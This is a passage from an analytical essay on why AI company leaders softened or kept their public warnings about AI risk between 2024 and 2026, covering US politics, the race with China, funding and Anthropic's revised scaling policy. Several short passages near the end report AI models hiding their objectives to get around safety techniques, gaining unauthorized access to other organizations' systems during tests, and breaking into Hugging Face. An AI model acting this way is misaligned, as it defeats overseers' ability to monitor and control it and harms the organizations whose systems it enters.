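Others drew different conclusions from DeepSeek's R1. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to rescind Biden's order, as Transformer recounts in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. At TED, Altman said R1 hadn't seemed to affect ChatGPT's growth, though he admitted OpenAI had been late to release open models.

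R1 does not seem to have changed leaders' minds about China. Amodei had called for tighter export controls a few weeks before its release, in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. Altman's response in April was about customers and products. DeepSeek may have made a Chinese lead more believable to other people, and so made it easier for leaders to argue that they had to compete with China. OpenAI warned the White House about the Chinese Communist Party less than two months after R1's release.

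### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei made his main statement on China before both R1 and the election, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about how AI could improve health, prosperity and government. He wrote there that he had mostly discussed risks until then because the market seemed likely to deliver many of the benefits anyway, people's choices could do more to change the risks, and he disliked hearing AI companies talk like propagandists for their own technology. But he had come to think that fear was not enough to motivate people, and that they also needed a future worth working toward. He had changed his mind about what was useful to say, but he did not claim that he now considered AI safe.

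The essay's plan for relations between countries is the entente strategy, which Amodei credited to a draft from the think tank RAND.

1. A coalition of democracies scales up AI quickly.
2. It restricts its rivals' access to advanced chips, so that its lead grows.
3. It uses the lead to build a superior military, and offers the economic benefits of AI to countries that cooperate.
4. As more countries accept, the holdouts face a stronger opponent and a better offer, until joining is in their interest too.

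In Transformer's summary, the bargain offered to authoritarian countries is to become liberal democracies in exchange for those benefits.

This argument is about risk throughout. Amodei feared that if China built powerful AI first, it could surpass the democracies "economically and militarily". He also thought a lead would help with loss of control. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, his April 2025 essay, argued that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to learn what happens inside AI models before building the most powerful ones. Without a lead, any company that stopped to do this would let a rival overtake it. In February 2025, Anthropic likewise said that the Paris summit should have treated both the democracies' lead and the risks of AI with more urgency. Even Amodei's optimism in *Machines of Loving Grace* was about a dangerous technology, since *The Adolescence of Technology*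 later used the same definition of "powerful AI" for the systems that worried him most.

### Whether a lead would buy time

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejected the entente plan shortly after Amodei published it. He called it "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Being first does not alone prevent loss of control, but Amodei would answer that a lead gives companies time to work on preventing it. Whether it does depends on how the coalition gets the lead. Suppose American companies would otherwise reach AGI in 2029 and Chinese companies in 2030. If chip restrictions delay China to 2031, the Americans gain a year that they could spend on safety. But if rapid scaling brings the American date forward to 2028, and alarm in Beijing brings the Chinese date forward to 2029,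 the lead is still one year and everyone has a year less to solve the problem. The entente includes both chip restrictions and rapid scaling, so it could increase or reduce the time available for safety work. The case for the restrictions is considerably stronger than the case for the scaling.

Someone also has to decide to use the lead over China to slow down. The United States can lead China without any one company leading its American rivals, so Anthropic could not slow down for long unless OpenAI and Google did too. Amodei's estimate of a seven-to-ten-month lead suggests that American companies had little time available in January 2025, even if they had all stopped together.

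Transformer disputes whether China is racing for AGI. China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, but they have a fraction of the money. If Transformer is right, the United States has more room to slow down than the entente implies, and more to lose by announcing a race. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the first line of the White House's AI Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

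### What a change of mind would predict

Leaders who really changed their minds should sound the same in private as in public. There is very little evidence of what they say in private. The company employee who called private concern "usually" genuine did so about a year before the 2024 election.

Leaders who had changed their minds should also sound the same to every audience, and Altman did not. He talked about loss of control at TED in April 2025, then left safety out of his spoken opening statement to the Senate in May. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, summarized the interview as treating alignment as urgent and unresolved. If Altman had stopped worrying, he would have had no reason to say this to a podcast audience. More likely, he had become more hopeful overall and chose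 how much of his remaining worry to share.

Finally, if leaders changed their minds, their views should follow technical news rather than elections. The start of 2025 is a poor test because DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, and either event could explain what leaders said that spring. Later events are a better test. If Altman relaxed because progress was smooth and OpenAI's systems behaved well, he should become more worried when those systems escape their operators' control, whoever is president. If fear of China came from DeepSeek's results, it should ease when Chinese models fall further behind.

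## The view that leaders adapted to a new government

Altman told podcast hosts more about the dangers of AI than he told senators. This suggests that AI leaders may have kept most of their beliefs and changed what they said to the government because a new government wanted to hear something different. A 2025 column in WIRED described the shift as a move from "Regulate Us" to "Unleash Us", and Lima-Strong called the May 2025 Senate hearing "a notable shift in posture" for Altman and some of the other executives. Axios (2025) reported that the tone on Capitol Hill had also moved sharply toward little or no regulation, so the executives may have been at least partly following the lawmakers.

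### What Washington could give and withhold

In 2025 frontier developers wanted a great deal from the federal government. They needed permits for data centers and power plants, and federal agencies could become large customers. Federal officials decided which advanced chips Nvidia could sell to China. Only the federal government could preempt state laws, meaning override them with a federal law or order on the same subject. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Congress considered banning most state AI laws that year without passing federal ones to replace them.

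These incentives could have changed what an executive said without changing what he believed. In 2023, an executive who asked senators for licensing had some chance of getting it, and the rules would have bound his rivals too. By 2025 he had almost no chance, and asking could annoy the people who controlled the permits, so he had good reason to warn less even if he was just as worried.

The word "safety" had also become partisan. Kraus explains that some Republicans suspected people who talked about "AI safety" of promoting left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate hearing a few weeks later, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". The suspicion had some basis, since people do use the term for work on misinformation and bias as well as on biological weapons. But Kraus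 thought it might lead the administration to distrust any discussion of AI risk, even when only a small part of it concerned misinformation or bias. Executives who wanted to discuss loss of control would therefore have had to make clear that they weren't calling for censorship.

Several of the officials came from a part of the industry where the 2023 warnings had little support. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, had been a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance. Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts.

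Talking about China had no such drawback. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer. OpenAI seems to have taken this approach. According to Transformer, the company mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 filing on the AI Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Fear of Beijing was probably not the main reason OpenAI wanted looser copyright rules. Transformer isn't a neutral observer of these companies, since its main funder works on catastrophic risks and, by its own account, has close links with Anthropic. However, readers can check the number of mentions against the filing.

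The argument about China persuaded Democrats too. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* quotes Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warning in 2025 that if America fell behind China on AI "we will fall behind everywhere". A company hoping to please both parties would therefore have had reason to talk about China whoever won in 2024. The election had more effect on how officials responded to requests for safety rules.

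### The inauguration

Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. Transformer lists $1 million donations from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Altman and Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, each gave $1 million of their own money. Altman also attended the inauguration, and a photograph published by Fox News (2025) shows him in the Capitol that day. The next day Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

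These gestures show that technology companies wanted good relations with the new president, but they are weaker evidence that leaders dropped their extinction warnings to suit him. The eight donations named here add up to $8 million, about 3 percent of the fund, and $1 million is a trivial sum for Microsoft. Meta and Nvidia had no extinction warnings to drop, and Wang had been arguing for a race with China for years. Altman is the most relevant donor because he had signed the extinction statement and later dropped his support for licensing. Even his donation shows only that he wanted access to the president.

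Musk doesn't fit this explanation easily. He was closer to Trump than any other AI executive, but *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) reports that in February 2025, a month after the inauguration, he still put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20 percent. So warning of extinction didn't by itself make someone unwelcome in Trump's circle. Perhaps Musk could risk it because his place there seemed secure, whereas Altman was still trying to establish his. It may also have helped that Musk made a prediction rather than asking for a licensing agency.

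### The Paris summit

In February 2025, several of these leaders spoke at or around the AI Action Summit in Paris. Earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, had concentrated on the dangers of advanced AI.

Vice President Vance spoke on February 11. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he told the delegates, according to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025); he was there to talk about "AI opportunity". He made four main points:

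- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and he wanted to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and no one would turn American AI into a tool for censorship.
- The administration would keep AI on a path that created jobs.

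The Washington Times (2025) quoted Vance's best-known line, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building things such as power plants and chip factories. He also said that too many industry leaders talked about AI replacing workers, and that they "really miss the point". Any executive in the audience would have learned that the administration disliked even warnings about jobs, which are far milder than warnings about extinction.

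The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which dozens of other countries, including China, signed. The signatories promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The declaration said little about safety, so the refusals are weak evidence that the two governments were rejecting it. The Future of Life Institute, which wants much stricter rules, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, as the think tank CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes.

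### Four leaders in Paris

Pichai had spoken the day before Vance. "The biggest risk could be missing out," he said, according to the prepared text published on Google's blog (Pichai 2025, *The AI Action Summit*). He named inaccurate answers, deepfakes, effects on jobs, energy use and a digital divide as risks, but left out loss of control, which he had raised on television in 2023. He wanted governments to rely on existing laws, fill the gaps in them, and keep their rules consistent across countries. He was optimistic about AI but did not frame it as a race with China, which he never mentioned.

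Altman said different things in different places. Four days before Vance's speech, OpenAI (2025) published a statement about the summit that began with economic growth but gave about half its length to safety. The company said it would keep the commitments it had made at Bletchley and Seoul, and it listed autonomy among the risks it tracked in its models. The next day, Altman published an op-ed in the French newspaper Le Monde, writing that "we must allow innovators to innovate", a line quoted in Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears*. He used the word "existential" to describe the European Union's economic future, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*.

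After Vance's speech, Altman told the conference that the vice president had "said a lot of things that I really liked". He singled out the scale of the economic opportunity, and in the remarks Fox News quotes he does not endorse Vance's line about hand-wringing. According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), he also told a reporter that the summit had a "very different energy" from the earlier ones, and that people were now saying "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe". OpenAI's executives said that in private meetings government leaders were more interested in getting data centers built in their countries than in safety. By that account, the pressure to change the subject came from governments.

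Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. He said rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and compared the difficulty to climate change. That same month he said there was "probably too much" responsibility on the people leading the technology, and that society needed to think about what governing bodies it should have, as Pillay reported. Pichai and Hassabis work for the same company and were at the same summit, where Pichai asked the audience to applaud Hassabis. Part of the contrast between them comes from the format, since Pichai was giving a prepared speech and Hassabis an interview. But the Future of Life Institute found more generally that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Google's do not. This is useful for a company that wants to be heard on both subjects, though nothing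 shows that Google planned it.

Amodei was the most critical, calling the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that AI might resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. His first demand was that democracies lead in AI and that authoritarian countries not use it to dominate others militarily. He then turned to biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and Anthropic's own evidence that models can deceive their users. He wanted governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans, a form of regulation, which Vance had just attacked at the summit. On the podcast Hard Fork, he explained part of his thinking in terms of how people would judge him when they looked back in 2026 and 2027, saying "I don't want to look like a fool" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2025).

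All four men knew what the administration wanted, but they responded differently. Politics alone can't explain this, so their beliefs and their companies' needs must account for some of the differences. Pichai's company had a large existing business to protect, so he had more to lose from an argument with Washington than Amodei did.

Paris is also a poor test of Trump's influence because the French hosts wanted optimism as well. In July 2024, four months before the American election, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, wrote that France had already "deprioritized" the risks that dominated Bletchley. Anne Bouverot, who organized the summit for France, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Pichai's speech would have suited President Emmanuel Macron just as well if Kamala Harris had won. Arthur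 Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, also called for faster adoption of AI, though he had no obvious need to please Trump.

### Advocacy and insincerity

People who ask a government for something usually start with what its officials care about. A doctor who wants money for vaccines may talk to a health minister about lives saved and to a finance minister about sick days, and believe both arguments. AI leaders can say that they, too, believe the arguments they make about China. Even Transformer, which is very critical of the race narrative, accepts that some people who promote it sincerely believe it. Amodei's Paris statement is a good example of honest advocacy, since he opened with democratic leadership in AI and then still asked for enforceable rules.

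This defense works well when a speaker changes the reasons for a request but keeps the request. It works less well for Altman, who had dropped his request for licensing by May 2025. He might answer, as he hinted at TED, that he had sincerely lost confidence in the government's ability to run such a system. Someone can reasonably want a regulator but not want a particular administration to control it. That would explain why he opposed a bad agency, but not why he left the danger out of his opening statement, when the senators had to decide whether any rules were needed. Even if everything he said there was sincere, the senators would have come away with a more reassuring picture than the one he gave podcast listeners two months later.

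### When and where the words should have changed

If leaders adapted to the new government, most of the change should fall between the election in November 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025. The record only partly fits this. OpenAI's harsh language about the Chinese Communist Party and Altman's rejection of vetting both came soon after the summit. But Altman and Amodei were already writing more optimistically before the election. Some leaders may have anticipated a Trump victory, though nobody could have been sure of one.

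If leaders were adapting to a new government, their language should also have changed most in front of federal officials. The evidence for this is better, since Altman was franker at TED than in the Senate. In November 2025 OpenAI said on its website that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", which is much closer to the warnings of 2023 than anything in Altman's Senate testimony.

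Finally, leaders who changed only their words can be expected to resume their warnings once doing so is less likely to hurt their companies, even if they have learned nothing new about the technology. This could happen if a new president takes office, if voters become frightened enough to force officials to listen, or if companies no longer need much from Washington. If the warnings returned while the White House was still hostile to them, either staying quiet must have become riskier for some other reason, or the leaders must have become more worried.

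## The view that commercial pressure drove the change

Altman and Amodei were already sounding more hopeful before Trump won the 2024 election, which politics alone can't easily explain. Their companies' need for money may explain it better. Each generation of models cost more to train than the last, so frontier developers needed more capital, more customers and fewer legal obstacles. Talk of extinction could have discouraged investors and customers and encouraged regulation.

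### OpenAI's investors and its structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer and has invested $13 billion, according to Transformer. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors learned that directors who owed a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders could suddenly put their money at risk.

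Investors in OpenAI's next large funding round, in October 2024, could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. The large round after that, led by the Japanese company SoftBank in March 2025, could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI finished the conversion in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares.

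| Round | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | up to $40 billion | $300 billion |
| February to March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| November 2026 | about $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion |

Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) lists OpenAI funding of $110 billion in February 2026 and $122 billion in March. These look like two stages of one round, because adding $122 billion to the February valuation of $730 billion, which excluded the new money, gives exactly $852 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion of the February total, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia therefore committed $80 billion between them, and their leaders, Bezos and Huang, had publicly dismissed fears of AI taking over.

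Some of the dates fit the commercial explanation well. Altman published "The Intelligence Age", his essay on coming prosperity, nine days before OpenAI announced its October 2024 funding round. The company sent the White House its warning about the Chinese Communist Party 18 days before it announced the $40 billion round. But OpenAI raised money so often that almost anything Altman said would come close to a round. He also signed the extinction statement four months after Microsoft had committed a reported $10 billion, so the warnings evidently hadn't frightened off his largest investor.

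### When extinction talk became a liability

The case that commercial pressure drove the change rests on Altman's changing incentives, as no public document shows an investor or lawyer telling him to stop talking about extinction. In June 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI, he could say that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Obsolete argues that by late 2024 AI companies no longer needed such fears to attract investors and engineers, if they ever had.

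Larger companies had worried about such warnings much earlier. According to the book that Obsolete cites, when Zuckerberg tried to quiet Musk in 2014, he was worried that lawmakers would come to think companies like Facebook might harm the world. OpenAI had little reason to share that worry until it had a large business for lawmakers to regulate. Once California legislators proposed binding safety rules in 2024, they could use a chief executive's own warning to support a bill that would cover his next product. Altman's turning point, if he had one, probably came between his signing of the extinction statement in May 2023 and his September 2024 essay, but there is no evidence to date it more exactly.

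The restructuring also gave OpenAI a reason to keep discussing AI's risks. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states and wanted assurances about its safety mission. Telling them that AI was harmless was unlikely to satisfy them. This may help explain why OpenAI kept writing about safety on its website while Altman was reassuring senators.

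Later events suggest that public fear of AI can cost OpenAI money, so an executive who frightens voters may also deter investors. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion in its latest round, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut its goal to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the decline in investor sentiment to concern about infrastructure spending and to possible new obstacles to building data centers after the 2026 midterm elections.

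### Selling and competing

Critics often merge two commercial pressures that work differently. The pressure to sell leads a company to describe AI as a race because the description wins contracts, investment or lighter regulation. The pressure to compete can keep a company moving fast even when all its leaders are terrified of the technology, because it expects to lose customers, staff and influence if it slows down.

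According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, which Transformer puts at more than $1.5 billion. He may well believe his argument, since a sincere person would also invest in their own forecast.

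Better evidence of commercial motives is that companies use the same race with China to justify opposite policies, each of which suits the company's own business. Nvidia, which sells chips, called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls.

Competition among American companies and competition with China should also lead to different attitudes to regulation. A company that fears being overtaken should welcome a rule that slows all its rivals equally, and OpenAI asked for roughly that in 2023. Competition among American companies therefore can't explain why Altman stopped asking. Competition with China might, because Congress can't license a Chinese laboratory. But Altman could have used that argument to call for an international agreement, as OpenAI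 did in 2023. Instead, he rejected mandatory vetting.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case of competition changing a company's position. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules requiring stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons. In the 2024 version it described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

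On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits the company to stopping alone if its safeguards fall short. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this wasn't enough to show that it was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.
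- The political climate was "anti-regulatory", and discussions of safety had made little headway in the federal government.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for a model's files "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

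Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or is close to having one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic hasn't yet matched their precautions. Neither promise applies in the situation people worry about most, a close race in which at least one company is careless.

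Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped devise such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite, gave a somewhat different account. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, he wrote that he was mainly correcting design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not new. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, including if rivals did not make similar commitments. But he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

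He also said that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds "could be extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. The rewritten policy does so by dropping the required pause or slowdown, which makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous and to keep building it.

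Karnofsky doubted that a voluntary agreement among companies would solve this. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, whereas in a standard prisoner's dilemma everyone would prefer that all of them stopped, and each keeps going only for fear that the others will. If he is right, companies that want to slow down need a government to make the unwilling ones slow down too.

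Anthropic weakened its promise about its own conduct because of competition, but it continued to describe AI as a possible catastrophe. Fear of falling behind is therefore a much better explanation of why people who worry about AI keep building it than of why Altman stopped mentioning extinction to senators.

### Whether the warnings were marketing too

Some critics think the warnings were always commercially motivated. In July 2026 John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's account of its agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face was "primarily a public-relations story". He said the account was part of a campaign that began with GPT-2 in 2019. The campaign's explicit message, he said, is that the technology is dangerous, while its implicit message is that the technology is powerful, deserves large investments and should have "privileged regulatory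 status". The last point is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself.

If companies warned about extinction to make money and then stopped for the same reason, the commercial explanation seems to fit anything they might say, which makes it hard to test. Obsolete answers the charge that the warnings were marketing by citing the silence of most of the largest technology companies. That is weak evidence, but Microsoft's example is stronger. Microsoft had more money at stake in OpenAI's reputation than anyone, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".

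The theory can still be defended if it specifies beforehand when each kind of talk benefits a company. Warnings might help a small laboratory recruit staff and raise its first billions, then hurt it once it has products to protect. This version predicts that leaders will warn less as their companies grow, which fits Altman fairly well.

The view that commercial pressure drove the change does not fit Anthropic, which was able to raise money from public investors after warning them about extinction. In the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages, against 38 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. Less than a month later, Anthropic sold its shares at $83,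 above the range it had set, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

A prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, though. Companies must disclose their risks and can be sued for leaving one out, particularly when the chief executive has discussed it in public for years. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The founders' letter to investors also presented Anthropic as a company created largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, so the warnings were part of the pitch.

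A company's statements about its technology are more informative when they could hurt its business. A warning meant as advertising would suggest that the technology is extremely powerful and that the company can handle it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Lawyers may have insisted on these disclosures, but the disclosures are still poor advertising for a company that sells to businesses.

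Actions that go against a company's commercial interests are even better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic added its stricter safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its models were dangerous, and later lost federal business by refusing military terms. Altman's public fear of superhuman AI in February 2015 is also some evidence of sincerity, because he had no AI company to promote yet. The 2023 request for licensing is much weaker evidence. Licensing would have burdened OpenAI, but it might have burdened smaller rivals more, so either a sincere or a cynical executive could have made the request.

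On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise had no condition about competitors, so it went further than the policy the company had adopted nine months earlier. Shareholders can't easily stop him, since the founders control 50.1 percent of the vote. Commitments to suppliers may constrain him more. Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so a long pause that drove customers away would quickly become expensive.

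### What commercial pressure would predict

If commercial pressure drives the language, company leaders should warn less before raising money or launching a major product, and more when they have less to lose. Anthropic did not follow this pattern. It submitted a draft prospectus to regulators on June 1, 2026, and in September, as the share sale approached, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet. The timing fits the view that warnings are good marketing, but it is harder to explain if they are a commercial liability.

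If commercial pressure drove the change, companies that earn their money differently should speak differently under the same government, as Nvidia and Anthropic do on export controls. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Those customers may pay more for a reputation for caution than the public does when buying a chatbot. Anthropic values that reputation enough to list a failure to manage safety as a threat to its brand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Musk fits this explanation less well, because he kept warning about AI while xAI was also raising billions of dollars from outside investors.

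OpenAI has postponed its own share offering, so this view can still be tested. If extinction talk is a liability for a company with OpenAI's mix of customers and investors, Altman should say less about it as the offering approaches, whatever happens in the White House or in AI research.

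## The view that the race argument is older than the 2024 election

People in American technology and defense had been talking about beating China since 2017, so the 2024 election may have changed the emphasis of an old argument more than its content. Changed beliefs, a new government and commercial pressure could each explain why AI leaders started making that argument too.

### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

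In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans in technology and defense noticed immediately. Transformer cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. OpenAI's 2025 warning that the Chinese Communist Party wanted "to overtake us by 2030" probably refers to the same plan.

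In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote that people were increasingly describing AI development as a race, and warned that this rhetoric could encourage developers to neglect safety. They accepted that it partly reflected real events, including China's announcement.

Altman's claim that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" also dates from 2017. It became widely known only through a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor covered in April 2026 in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, recounts that Altman repeatedly made the claim to intelligence officials and, when they asked for his source, said "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions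 From US Government*, reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program. China's published plan announced an ambition to lead in AI, not a crash program to build AGI.

The investigation also describes a plan that OpenAI staff discussed in 2017 and called the "countries plan". Greg Brockman reportedly suggested playing world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps in a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would need to fund the company. Landymore writes that OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says people only discussed ideas at a high level. If the reporting is right, five years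 before ChatGPT, people at OpenAI saw rivalry between governments as a way to raise money.

Zuckerberg publicly used the race argument against regulation in 2018. He told senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat" and that the United States would fall behind them if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. He was defending Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal and wasn't talking about AGI, but AI companies used an argument with the same structure in 2025. Zuckerberg still makes it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an August 2026 essay in which he recommended actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

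By 2021 the argument had official backing. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt and including many industry insiders, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". The commissioners wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says race rhetoric has grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an institutional position.

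### Why the same people worried about China and extinction

Some of the people behind the chip controls came from the small field of catastrophic risk research. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had worked at Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in Biden's White House.

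They also shared a funder in Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks. It funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. It is also Transformer's main funder.

Concerns about extinction and about losing an AI race rest on many of the same assumptions. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "dominance doctrine" from an "extinction doctrine". People who hold either view broadly agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. Under the dominance doctrine, AI systems take over AI research,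 so a country with a small lead pulls further ahead until it can easily disarm its rivals.

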